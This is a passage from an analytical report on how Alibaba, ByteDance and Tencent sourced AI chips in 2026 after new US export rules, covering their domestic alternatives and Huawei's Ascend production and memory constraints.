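It did exempt commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use. This matters a great deal to ByteDance, which can keep using rented chips to choose videos for TikTok's users. But the exemption depends on what the chips are used for, and the same chips could train a Doubao model. A data-centre owner relying on the exemption would need to know what ByteDance was running.

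Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. ByteDance's largest known plans were in Malaysia and Brazil. American companies are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files reports. Oracle could therefore keep expanding in Southeast Asia, but it would still need a licence to supply Tencent.

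### What happened to existing contracts

The rule did not cancel existing leases. A data centre already supplying significant computing to Chinese companies has 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Otherwise, the bureau says, it may "face future export restrictions".

The owner of the chips faces the threat of losing access to new ones. Oracle and Nscale depend on buying the latest chips, so this would normally be worse for them than losing one customer. That gives them a strong reason to stop serving Chinese companies if they can't get a licence, even though the chips are already installed.

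Projects still waiting for hardware are in a weaker position because the 90-day period covers only services that already existed. Suppliers would need a licence to ship any B200s that had not yet left for ByteDance's Malaysian project. Some chips already on their way are temporarily exempt. The difference between planned and running capacity therefore matters more than it did in October.

Owners may also worry about their past business. Morrison Foerster notes that the bureau made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese customers. Wiley Rein thinks the rule greatly narrows the old position on cloud computing but does not entirely reverse it. Tencent had reportedly agreed to pay Oracle about $2.1 billion in advance. Whether Tencent could recover the money if Oracle failed to get a licence would depend on the contract, which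 neither company has published.

### The first reactions

Alibaba warned on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its data-centre expansion abroad and said it was still assessing the consequences. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts that the company might lower its 20-gigawatt target, which would reduce its planned capital expenditure. These statements are stronger evidence than its list of new locations that Alibaba had been counting on advanced AI chips abroad, because a rule about such chips would have little effect on a network made up mainly of ordinary servers. Tencent had said on 18 November that the rule would probably delay its next models.

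The companies then began to reconsider what they would buy in 2027. On 2 December, Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, cited four people familiar with the matter as saying that all three were redirecting part of their budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese suppliers. TechNode's article the next day summarized this report and had no sources of its own, so it does not independently confirm it.

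The firmest details are about Tencent, which two people said was considering moving as much as half of its budget for buying and renting Nvidia chips and related hardware. If it lost all access to Nvidia chips, most of the money would go to Chinese suppliers.

Half of the RMB30 billion that Tencent had reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips in 2027 is RMB15 billion. The actual shift could be larger, because the RMB30 billion was a minimum and may not have included rent, or smaller, because Tencent was only considering a shift of "as much as half". At September prices, RMB15 billion would buy about 190,000 of Huawei's 950PRs or 60,000 of its 950DTs. The 950DT is the closer replacement for overseas capacity because it is the training version.

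Two people said Alibaba and ByteDance were making similar changes but gave no amounts. None of the money was certain to go to Huawei. Huawei would probably remain Tencent's largest Chinese supplier, but Tencent might also give more business to Enflame, a chip designer it has invested in. Alibaba planned to spend more on its own chip unit, T-Head. ByteDance planned to spend more on chips it designs itself while continuing to buy from Huawei and Cambricon.

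In early December, none of the companies had decided how much to move. They were waiting to see how strictly Washington would enforce the rule.

### Choice or compulsion?

The timing suggests that the three companies were forced to turn to Huawei. Two months before the report, Tencent had reportedly committed to its largest overseas lease, and in October all three had placed huge orders for Nvidia's RTX PRO 5500. They began to revise their budgets within about two weeks of a rule that threatened the leases. Huawei's chips had not improved enough in those two weeks to explain the change, although DeepSeek published encouraging results from its Ascend chips on 1 December.

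Tencent's plan also depended on the restrictions. It would move up to half of the money under the new rule, and most of it if Nvidia chips became unavailable. If Tencent had come to prefer Huawei, it would have had less reason to tie the amount to US policy. The people who spoke to Reuters also expected Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment to slow, which suggests that domestic chips could not fully replace what they were losing.

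The overseas leases are good evidence of what the companies wanted before November, but not a direct comparison of Nvidia with Huawei. Huawei chips were hardly an option in a foreign data centre, since the US government had warned in 2025 that using them without permission could break its export rules. Some of the rented capacity was also for foreign customers, whom the companies would have wanted to serve from abroad anyway. But neither reason explains why Tencent trained its own models in Southeast Asia. It could have trained them in China on Ascend chips if it had considered the chips good enough and been able to get them.

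The companies still had some choice in how they responded. Even before the rule, they were paying for computing abroad while ordering from Huawei at home. Huxiu says several news outlets reported in April that the companies had paid deposits for Huawei's new chips. It does not name the outlets, so this is weak evidence of a firm commitment, but buying from both sides is consistent with hedging. After the rule, nothing forced Alibaba to favour T-Head or ByteDance to favour its own designs. The US government pushed their spending away from Nvidia, and the companies chose to divide it among several Chinese suppliers.

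The licensing decisions due by February 2027 could show whether the change will last. If Oracle gets permission to keep supplying Tencent and Tencent moves the money back to Nvidia, the December plan was a switch Tencent was forced to make. It would be much better evidence of hedging if Tencent got its overseas chips and still gave Chinese suppliers a large part of the original Nvidia budget.

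## Which other Chinese chips did they buy or design themselves?

Each of the three companies had a Chinese source of AI chips besides Huawei in 2026. Alibaba designs its own through its subsidiary T-Head. Tencent owns part of the chip designer Enflame. ByteDance buys from several smaller firms and is trying to develop a chip itself. Only Alibaba's alternative supply came close in size to the reported Ascend orders.

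### Alibaba's Zhenwu chips

Alibaba set up T-Head in September 2018 and owns all of it. T-Head introduced three AI chips in 2026 under the name Zhenwu. In the table, the figures for the first two chips come from TrendForce, and those for the third come from *T-Head unveils Zhenwu V900 AI chip* (Wu, 2026).

| | Zhenwu 810E | Zhenwu M890 | Zhenwu V900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | January 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 |
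| Memory (gigabytes) | 96 | 144 | 216 |
| Link speed between chips (gigabytes a second) | 700 | 800 | 1,200 |
| Claimed performance | Similar to Nvidia's H20 | Three times the 810E | Three times the M890 |

Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called the V900 the most powerful AI chip in China. Outsiders can't easily check this because, as *Alibaba unveils Zhenwu V900 AI accelerator* (Downing, 2026) pointed out, Alibaba gave no figure for the chip's computing speed. Multiplying the company's claimed performance gains gives a rough estimate. The H20 runs at 148 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, so the M890 would reach about 440, close to Huawei's 950PR. The V900 would reach about 1,330, a third more than Nvidia's H200. But Alibaba did not define "performance", and if it measured the newer chip with shorter numbers than the older one, the real gain is smaller.

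Nobody could use the V900 in 2026 either. Mass production is due in the first quarter of 2027, according to ChinaTechNews's *Alibaba says its new Zhenwu V900 is China’s most powerful AI chip* (2026), and large clusters are due in the second quarter, according to CFi.CN's transcript of Alibaba's November earnings call. That is still earlier than T-Head's previous plan to release the chip in the third quarter.

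T-Head was already making its older chips in quantity. It had delivered 470,000 by February 2026, according to TrendForce's *Alibaba’s T-Head Reportedly Hits 470K Chip Shipments* (2026), and 560,000 by 20 May, according to CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases new AI chip, stepping up hardware race* (2026). That is roughly 30,000 chips a month. ChinaTechNews repeated the 560,000 figure in September, but the count probably dates from May, because it appeared with May's figure of more than 400 outside customers, and Alibaba was claiming more than 650 by September.

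More than 60% of the chips delivered by February were for outside customers, which leaves at most about 190,000 for Alibaba's own work. CnTechPost names China Telecom, the carmaker FAW and Shanghai Pudong Development Bank among the customers. So Alibaba Cloud has persuaded at least some of its clients to use non-Nvidia chips, though they may not all have rewritten their programs. Alibaba also sells access to ready-made models that it runs on M890 systems, and customers who use those models don't have to work with the chip's software.

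Alibaba has gone furthest in training. Huxiu's October article reports that Alibaba claimed in March to be using T-Head chips on a large scale to train and run Qwen. On 19 November, Eddie Wu said that Alibaba was training the next generation of Qwen models on them. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, treats this as a landmark because Chinese developers had usually trained on foreign chips and kept domestic ones for inference. Wu did not say how much of the training ran on T-Head chips. He expected them to fully support training the largest models by the first quarter of 2027, which suggests that they could not yet do so in November.

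He also said that after 2027 the vast majority of Alibaba's new AI chips would probably come from T-Head, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). For inference, Alibaba would buy more types of chip, including some from other Chinese producers. Huawei could be one of them, but a switch to Huawei seems unlikely because Alibaba plans to keep the most demanding work on its own chips and divide some of the rest among suppliers.

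Alibaba cut its forecast for cloud growth in the next financial year from 50% to between 30% and 45%. Wu did not expect growth above 50% to return until the second half of 2028, as domestic computing expanded. He also expected much better profit margins by then, because Alibaba would no longer rely mainly on chips bought from other companies.

### ByteDance's smaller suppliers

ByteDance has nothing like T-Head, so it has bought from more outside firms. By June 2026 it was already using chips from Huawei and Cambricon. That month two people told Reuters that it was also in talks with Iluvatar CoreX, a Shanghai designer that had mainly supplied government projects. Under terms that were not yet final, Iluvatar would ship ByteDance at least 50,000 chips during the year, mostly for inference, according to Reuters' *ByteDance to purchase AI chips from Iluvatar CoreX* (2026).

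Three days later, Liu's South China Morning Post article on ByteDance's suppliers reported that ByteDance had already bought tens of thousands of Iluvatar chips at a favourable price. Both accounts could be right if ByteDance bought a first batch while negotiating a larger deal. By September, a Reuters source put the year's shipments to ByteDance at 100,000 chips. The broker Huatai Securities had expected Iluvatar to ship only a little over 100,000 chips to all its customers in 2026, so either Iluvatar had increased production or ByteDance was taking nearly all of its chips.

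Huatai put the average price of Iluvatar's inference series at RMB12,000, less than a quarter of what the cheaper 950PR cost in March. At that price, 50,000 chips would cost RMB600 million and 100,000 would cost RMB1.2 billion, or 3% of the RMB40 billion that ByteDance reportedly planned to spend on Ascend chips. Some of the chips may have been more expensive training models. Huatai's forecasts imply revenue of about RMB30,000 for each chip Iluvatar ships, but even at that price, 100,000 chips would cost only RMB3 billion.

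ByteDance was a very large customer for Iluvatar, whose 2025 revenue was RMB1 billion. For ByteDance, the purchase was closer to a trial of another supplier, or a way to get some extra inference capacity in a year when it could not buy enough other chips.

ByteDance was also considering chips from Kunlunxin, which belongs to the search company Baidu, and was talking to a few other domestic designers. One of Reuters's sources said Tencent already used Kunlunxin chips.

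### ByteDance's own chip

ByteDance began building an AI chip team in 2019. It wanted an accelerator like the Tensor Processing Units that Google designs for its own AI work. A company that knows which models it will run can save electricity by leaving out circuits it doesn't need.

In February 2026, ByteDance expected samples of an inference chip by the end of March, according to *ByteDance developing AI chip, in manufacturing talks with Samsung, sources say* (Mo, Potkin and Pan, 2026). It planned to make at least 100,000 chips that year and perhaps 350,000 eventually. TechNode's *ByteDance said to be developing AI chip* (2026) reported that ByteDance's manufacturing talks with Samsung also covered memory chips, which were scarce.

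By November the outlook was worse. TechNode's *ByteDance’s AI chip chief has submitted his resignation, report says* (2026) cited a report by the Chinese outlet LatePost that the chip had reached tape-out, when designers send a finished design to the factory, but had performed below expectations. The team was working on a successor chip, and the team's head, Shi Yunfeng, had resigned. ByteDance is therefore unlikely to have made anywhere near 100,000 useful chips in 2026. In December it reportedly planned to spend more on its own designs, but that plan depends on a chip that was still in development.

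ByteDance is also designing a CPU with help from the American company Qualcomm. In *ByteDance targets early next year for next-generation CPU*, Chen (2026) expects the chip in early 2027. A CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs a server's ordinary software, so it can't replace an Ascend or Nvidia accelerator.

吕 (2026) reported on 6 December, in *字节跳动回应国产芯片采用进度*, that ByteDance had finished pre-training its Seed-OSS models on Chinese chips and would use the experience for larger runs on the next generation. ByteDance did not name the chipmaker. Huawei is the obvious candidate because it is ByteDance's largest domestic supplier, but Cambricon and Iluvatar, which has a series of training chips, are also possible.

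### Tencent and Enflame

Tencent owns part of the Shanghai chipmaker Enflame, an arrangement between owning a chip unit and buying on the open market. It invested RMB5.1 billion in Enflame, which was founded in 2018, over five funding rounds, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmaker Enflame wins IPO approval* (2026). Enflame listed on the Shanghai stock exchange on 11 September. Dina (2026) reports in *Tencent-backed chipmaker Enflame nearly triples in its Shanghai debut* that the company was worth RMB170.9 billion at the end of its first day. Tencent's stake after the listing was 17.95%, according to China Money Network's *Enflame Technology Skyrockets 200% in Shanghai IPO* (2026), or about RMB31 billion at that valuation.

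Tencent is also Enflame's largest customer and accounted for 84% of its revenue in 2025. Enflame expected revenue of RMB2.3 billion to RMB3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If Tencent's share stayed the same, it spent RMB1.9 billion to RMB2.5 billion in that period, enough to buy 24,000 to 31,000 of Huawei's 950PRs at September prices. Enflame's revenue figures come from a listed company's filings, so they are more reliable than almost anything known about Tencent's purchases from Huawei.

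Tencent's management has been vague about its other suppliers, referring to "China-designed ASICs" (application-specific integrated circuits, or chips made for a narrow set of tasks). The phrase could cover chips from Enflame, Kunlunxin or Huawei. In May, James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, said that Chinese AI chips would become available in large quantities in the second half of the year. In November, its president, Martin Lau, said that all Chinese companies would have to rely on domestic chips in the longer run, Hürriyet Daily News reports. Neither man named Huawei in these remarks. The claim that Huawei is Tencent's largest domestic supplier comes from a single unnamed source, though Enflame's small revenue makes it plausible.

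### How these purchases compare with the Ascend orders

The values below are approximate and cover different periods.

| Buyer and chip | Reported quantity | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| Technology companies including all three, Ascend 950PR | Hundreds of thousands ordered by April 2026 | At least RMB10 billion to 14 billion |
| ByteDance, all Ascend chips | No count | More than RMB40 billion planned for 2026 |
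| Alibaba and its customers, Zhenwu | 560,000 delivered by May 2026, over several years | More than RMB10 billion a year |
| ByteDance, Iluvatar | 50,000 to 100,000 in 2026 | RMB0.6 billion to 3 billion |
| Tencent, Enflame | No count | RMB1.9 billion to 2.5 billion in nine months of 2026 |
| ByteDance, its own chip | 100,000 planned for 2026 | Unknown |

The Zhenwu count looks larger than the Huawei orders, but most of those chips were weaker because T-Head introduced the M890 only in May. If all 560,000 were as fast as the H20, they would do as much 16-bit arithmetic as about 195,000 of the slower version of the 950PR. The true figure is likely to be lower, since some were probably older and slower than the H20. Even so, Alibaba had an alternative roughly as large as the lowest plausible estimate of the spring orders. This may partly explain why there is so little later evidence of Alibaba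 buying from Huawei.

ByteDance and Tencent had no such alternative. Their known purchases from Iluvatar and Enflame would not have replaced a large Ascend order, but this comparison excludes ByteDance's spending on Cambricon chips, which could be substantial.

### Market shares in 2026

Estimates for the whole market also put Huawei well ahead of the other Chinese designers. The Bernstein forecast that Huxiu reported on 2 October puts Huawei above 50% and Nvidia at about 8%, which leaves up to 42% for everyone else.

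Morgan Stanley's estimate of about $21 billion for all Chinese suppliers roughly agrees. If Nvidia had 8% of the market and Chinese firms had the rest, the whole market would be about $22.8 billion, and Huawei's $12 billion forecast would be 53% of it. The other Chinese firms would share about $9 billion.

The 8% that Bernstein forecast for Nvidia now looks too low. It would amount to about $1.8 billion, but Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the three months to late October. Bernstein made its forecast before Nvidia disclosed those sales.

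Reuters reported that Chinese makers had nearly 41% of the market for servers with AI accelerators in 2025. A server's price includes much besides the AI chip, so subtracting this figure from the 2026 forecasts would mismeasure growth. Still, it is clear enough that Chinese makers' share was rising and that a large part of the market was going to Chinese firms other than Huawei.

### Buying from a competitor

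Huawei Cloud competes with all three companies, so Huawei could supply its own cloud first when Ascend chips are short. Huawei can also see from a large order how much capacity a competitor is about to add. Its price rises hurt these customers more than they hurt Huawei Cloud, whose payments go to another part of the same company.

These are risks, not known practices of Huawei's, but Alibaba has said that it will favour itself in this way. Eddie Wu told investors that T-Head's best chips would go first to developing Alibaba's own models and to its closest partners. ByteDance and Tencent therefore have as much reason to be wary of T-Head as of Huawei. Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Chip Design to Meet Surging Demand for AI* (2026) notes that T-Head is trying to compete with Huawei in chips, which gives Alibaba an extra reason to be wary of Huawei.

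Chinese tech companies seem willing to buy chips from rivals. ByteDance was considering chips from Baidu, a competitor, and Tencent reportedly already used them. Rivalry matters more when one competitor supplies most of a company's chips. Having a second supplier ready is then useful, even if the company rarely buys from it. Tencent also owns a stake in Enflame, so some of what it pays Enflame for chips comes back to it as a shareholder.

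### What it costs to run several kinds of chip

Each kind of chip needs its own software work, so a company with three large models and four kinds of chip has up to 12 combinations to port, test and tune. It also has to keep spare machines of each kind, because a program prepared for one can't simply move to another when a machine breaks. Splitting one training run across different makers' chips is harder still, because the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones at every step.

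In late November DeepSeek updated its code for a calculation that long requests rely on, and the code reached 98.5% of the Ascend 950's peak speed, 吕 reports. Engineers would have to redo much of that tuning for a Zhenwu or an Iluvatar chip. The Chinese developer MiniMax has adapted its new M4 model to both Huawei's 950DT and Alibaba's M890, which shows that supporting two suppliers is feasible. It had to redesign part of the model to cope with limited memory, but some of that redesign should help on both chips.

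The cost per chip of supporting a new design depends heavily on the size of the order. If the work takes 50 engineers a year, at RMB1 million each, the RMB50 million would add 8% to the cost of 50,000 Iluvatar chips but only about 0.1% to a RMB40 billion Ascend budget. This favours one or two large suppliers. A small supplier has to offer a low price or arrive when little else is available, and Iluvatar did both.

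Chipmakers can do some of this work themselves. *Alibaba open-sources AI chip software, launches Zhenwu cloud supernode service* (Wang, 2026) reports that T-Head published the code of its Zhenwu software in July. Huawei has been doing much the same with CANN.

Designing a chip costs far more than supporting one. ByteDance's chip team had reportedly grown to 1,000 people (All About Industries, *Bytedance Allegedly Plans to Produce Self-Developed AI Chips at Samsung*). At the same assumed RMB1 million each, the staff would cost RMB1 billion a year before any manufacturing costs. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is RMB10,000 per chip, nearly the price of an Iluvatar inference chip. Spread over 350,000, it falls to about RMB2,900. ByteDance would need to make its chip in large numbers for the saving to be worthwhile, and in 2026 it did not yet have a design good enough to do so.

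## Could Huawei deliver what was ordered?

Huawei probably delivered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs in 2026, but it could not make enough Ascend chips to fill every order. In September Eric Xu, its rotating chairman, told reporters that future sales depended more on how many chips Huawei could supply than on how hard it promoted them. He expected supply and demand for AI chips to balance worldwide in about 2029, and perhaps later in China, according to Huxiu's *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达* (2026). Huawei has an interest in describing its chips as scarce, but the 950PR's price had risen by about a third since the start of the year, which is consistent with a shortage.

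### Making the silicon

The 950PR starts as a silicon wafer at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which uses a 7-nanometre-class process called N+3. ("7-nanometre" refers to a generation of manufacturing, not the size of any part of the chip.) TSMC prints the finest patterns on its newest chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Export controls keep those machines out of China, so SMIC has to build up its patterns in several steps with older equipment.

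In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) worked out one of these sequences by taking apart a Huawei phone processor made on N+3. SMIC appears to print lines 128 nanometres apart, coat their sides with a thin film, then remove the original lines, which leaves two strips for every line. Repeating this leaves four strips for each original line, 32 nanometres apart. Each round adds coating, etching and cleaning steps that can spoil the wafer. N+3 is about as dense as TSMC's N6 process, but it is less mature and costs more.

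Huawei's earlier output is a poor guide to how well SMIC can make AI chips. Many of the processor dies (the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer) in the 910C came from TSMC, where Huawei had placed orders through a shell company. The 950PR depends much more on SMIC.

### How many chips a wafer yields

Defects can land anywhere on a wafer, so larger dies are more likely to contain them. In Epoch AI's example, if 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. By the same calculation, about 35% of the 950's 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 18% of the 910C's larger dies.

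A standard wafer fits roughly 140 of the smaller dies or 80 of the larger. Both chips need two dies, so one wafer would supply about 24 Ascend 950s or seven 910Cs. Huawei can probably also use some faulty dies by switching off the bad cores and selling the chip as the 28-core version.

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of dies that work. In 2025 Morgan Stanley expected it to reach 30% for AI chips by the end of that year, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. If one finished package in five fails, the planned 750,000 950PRs would take a little over 3,000 wafers a month at a 35% yield and about 11,000 at a 10% yield.

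SMIC should have had that much capacity. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives a forecast of 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, although phone processors and other companies' AI chips need many of them. The article also gives JP Morgan's gloomier forecast that Huawei would get 800,000 to 850,000 large dies from Chinese factories that year. The same area of silicon would make 700,000 to 744,000 Ascend 950s, slightly fewer than Huawei planned for the 950PR alone. However, JP Morgan was counting dies of about 700 square millimetres, and smaller dies fail less often. SMIC could probably make enough silicon for Huawei's plan, but perhaps not for many extra orders.

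### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is harder to get. Shilov, a writer for Tom's Hardware, points out that one mistake in stacking the memory dies ruins the whole package. If each layer of an eight-layer stack had a 95% chance of success, about two-thirds of stacks would work. With 12 layers, just over half would.

Before US controls on this memory took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million foreign stacks. Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was only beginning to produce its own. Huawei avoided much of this problem by giving the 950PR slower memory, which CXMT could probably supply in quantity by early 2026.

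Epoch AI estimated Huawei's output for the year from the memory available for each chip.

| Chip | Likely source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 | Reported plan or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower Chinese memory | 750,000 | 750,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile and smuggled stacks | 430,000 | About 600,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, plus smuggled stacks | 320,000 | Low hundreds of thousands |

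The total of 1.5 million matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. This doesn't confirm the 950PR figure, because Epoch AI took that figure from press reports of Huawei's own plan. Epoch AI calculated its estimates for the other two chips separately, and it acknowledges that the smuggled part is highly speculative.

If the 910C estimate is right, Huawei fell about 170,000 chips short of its plan for that model. This older chip had sold out in China by late August (Liang, 2026, *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*). That is consistent with the foreign memory running out, although strong demand could also explain it.

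CXMT's expansion came too late to help much in 2026. Epoch AI uses a forecast that the company would raise its high-bandwidth memory production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. Turning a wafer into part of a finished Ascend chip takes about five months, so wafers started after July would reach customers in 2027. Epoch AI also assumes that the 950DTs of 2026 have 96 gigabytes of memory, not the 144 that Huawei advertises for the larger version, because CXMT is more likely to be able to mass-produce the shorter memory stacks. A buyer would then need 25 chips instead of 17 to store Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max at one byte per parameter.

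### Eight months from wafer to chip

In packaging, a factory mounts two processor dies and the memory on a common base and connects them. A failure at this stage wastes working parts. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of packages succeed. At that rate, Huawei would have to start about 940,000 packages to finish 750,000 950PRs, and would lose about 375,000 good dies. China has large, experienced packaging companies, so packaging probably limits production less than memory does.

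JP Morgan estimated that a 910C took about eight months to make, six for the wafer and two for packaging and assembly. Tom's Hardware compares this with about three months at TSMC, but that figure covers only the wafer. 3DTested puts TSMC's total at four to five months, with 90 to 100 days for the wafer and another 30 to 60 for advanced packaging. SMIC therefore takes one and a half to two times as long. The lack of EUV machines can't be the whole reason, since TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without them and was still faster. SMIC may have too few of the better older machines, or a less efficient factory.

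If the 950PR also takes eight months, a chip SMIC started on 1 May 2026 would be ready in early January 2027. For delivery between July and December 2026, SMIC would have had to start chips between November 2025 and April 2026. It would already have begun most of those wafers when the first bulk orders came around the end of March. The rush of orders after DeepSeek released V4 in late April would have come too late to add any chips in 2026. Even with a five-month cycle, a wafer started in May would not become a finished chip until October.

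Huawei therefore had to decide how many chips to make before it knew how many its customers would order. The spring orders mostly affected who would get the chips. A customer who ordered in May could still receive chips that summer if Huawei used dies it had already made, but those chips would not be available to other customers. Better yields could raise output without new wafers, which may be how the people who spoke to the Financial Times thought Huawei could beat its $12 billion revenue forecast.

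The newspaper reported in May that two plants dedicated to Huawei would open later in the year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, had earlier estimated that Huawei spent more than $9 billion on tools, partly to equip its own factories and partly to copy them. Neither plant could add much to deliveries in 2026, even if it opened on time, because a plant that started its first wafers in July would not finish them until about January and would then still have to send them for packaging.

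*Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei also moved up the Ascend 960DT, the training version of its next generation, by three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. On an eight-month cycle, the first wafers would have started between May and July 2026. Epoch AI expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process and Huawei to get much of its extra speed by using more silicon per chip. The 960 therefore probably took up some of SMIC's capacity in the second half of 2026, while customers were still waiting for the 950.

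### Joining many chips into one system

A company that uses 950PRs to recommend videos can put a few cards in each server. To train or run very large models, it needs many chips that exchange data quickly. Huawei compensates for its weaker chips mainly by connecting more of them.

Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 links 384 of the older 910C chips across 16 racks, with copper cables inside each rack and optical cables between racks. Nvidia's comparable system links 72 chips in a single rack. In both systems, all the chips can send data to one another at full speed at the same time, though each Nvidia chip's connection is more than twice as fast.

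Huawei's Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which it scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, connects up to 8,192 chips. Each rack holds 64 chips, 16 racks make a pod of 1,024, and eight pods make the full system. Chips close together have fast, direct links. Data going to a distant pod has to pass through switches that many other chips are using, and can be delayed there. Huawei advertises how fast each chip can send data into the network, but buyers can't tell from that figure how fast the data will arrive at the other end.

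How much this matters depends on the model. Many large models consist of hundreds of parts, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Engineers can spread the experts over many chips so that each chip holds less, and the messages between chips are small. Such a model may run well on a SuperPoD if the software keeps most messages local. Xu told reporters that Huawei led the world in making many chips work as one computer. Epoch AI also considers this Huawei's most competitive area, but found too little evidence from real workloads to conclude that it makes up for the weaker chips.

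Connecting more chips also takes more electricity. Tom's Hardware puts the CloudMatrix 384 at about 300 petaflops and nearly four times the power of Nvidia's comparable GB200 system. At 16 bits, 72 of Nvidia's B200 chips would reach about 160 petaflops. Huawei's system does almost twice as much arithmetic for nearly four times the power, so it uses about twice as much electricity for the same work. The gap could be wider in practice, because Nvidia's software usually uses more of each chip's capacity.

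A Chinese internet company can bear that cost. If a CloudMatrix draws 550 kilowatts all year and electricity costs RMB0.5 per kilowatt-hour, the bill is about RMB2.4 million, compared with around RMB35 million for its 384 chips at RMB90,000 each. Finding sites with enough power and cooling is a bigger problem. A large system also has thousands of optical parts that can fail, and it can't run at full scale until Huawei has delivered all its chips.

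### What had arrived by December

Reuters's sources expected mass production of the 950PR to begin in April, while the Financial Times later reported a March start. Huawei began selling a card with the chip on 20 March, so it must have had some finished chips by then, made from wafers that SMIC had probably started processing the previous summer.

Many of the later milestones were launches or exhibitions, which did not put chips in customers' hands.

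| Date in 2026 | Event | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| July | Huawei's Atlas 950 system appears at an AI trade fair | An exhibition |
| September | China Telecom and Huawei start a 950DT cluster in Shanghai | Up to 1,024 chips at a state company |
| 30 September | Huawei Cloud's Ascend 950 service due to open in China | Chips for Huawei's own business |
| November | A 950DT cluster for foreign users starts in Shantou | A working site worth RMB1 billion |
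| 1 December | DeepSeek says Ascend chips handle substantial traffic | Use by a customer, number of chips unknown |

*China AI compute race enters supernode era* (Li, 2026) reports the trade fair appearance, and ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reports the two clusters. These reports show that Huawei had the 950DT working at customers' sites by its planned date, and slightly earlier in Shanghai. But the numbers were small. At September's price of RMB250,000 a card, the whole Shantou budget would buy at most 4,000 cards.

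Huawei said in September that customers had deployed more than 1,000 of its supernodes. These were Ascend 910C systems, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026), though some coverage mentioned the figure alongside the Ascend 950. If each had 384 chips, they would contain at least 384,000, a believable share of the 910Cs made since 2024. Huawei said only that its Ascend 950 supernodes had entered commercial use.

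Xu also said that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), but this was Huawei's own count in a year when Nvidia could hardly sell there. SMIC's results are also indirect evidence. Global Times' *Chinese chip giant SMIC's Q2 net profit jumps nearly 262%* (2026) reports record quarterly revenue of $3.006 billion, up 36% from a year earlier, but that covers all of SMIC's customers and its many older kinds of chip.

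None of these reports updated the $12 billion forecast or gave the number of 950PRs Huawei had shipped. A rough estimate assumes that Huawei kept to its plan and shipped nearly all of the year's 950PRs in the second half. Customers would then have had about 625,000 by the end of November if monthly shipments were equal, or about 520,000 if shipments rose steadily from zero in July. Delays at SMIC could easily have made the real number lower.

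Huawei did not disclose how many of those cards went to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent, and neither did the three companies. The best evidence that they received a substantial number still comes from unnamed sources who ranked Huawei as the largest Chinese supplier to ByteDance and Tencent, but those rankings could include 910Cs.

### Who else wanted the chips

DeepSeek is the largest known competitor for Huawei's supply. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, all for inference, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Neither company confirmed the plan (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*).

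AsiaAI.FYI's *DeepSeek's Huawei Order* (2026) gives the order an estimated value of $2.56 billion, or $16,000 a chip. That looks too low unless DeepSeek gets a large discount. Huawei's September price comes to about $37,000 a card, and even its lowest quotes two months earlier were around $25,000.

According to Bloomberg's sources, cited by Outlook Business, a shortage of advanced memory could limit 950DT production to the low hundreds of thousands in 2026, and DeepSeek's order might take more than a year to fill. The order equals half of Epoch AI's estimate for the year. But DeepSeek did not need all the chips at once, because its site might not begin even partial operation until late 2027 or early 2028, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Most of the competition for chips would therefore come in 2027, when Tencent might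 need 950DTs to replace the Nvidia chips it rents abroad.

Other AI developers wanted similar quantities. Xu told reporters that leading Chinese laboratories now needed clusters of about 200,000 cards to train their largest models. Two such clusters would take more 950DTs than Huawei was likely to make in 2026.

State-owned companies had bought most of the 910Cs and, as China Telecom's clusters show, were also early users of the 950DT. Huawei Cloud also needed chips for its own service, which rents out clusters of 1,024 cards. It planned to open the service to customers outside China on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Foreign buyers were a smaller threat to the three companies' supply. Huawei was limiting sales abroad because it could not fully meet demand at home, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's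 *Huawei заявила про дефіцит AI-чипів та прискорення випуску нових поколінь* (2026), which cites Reuters.

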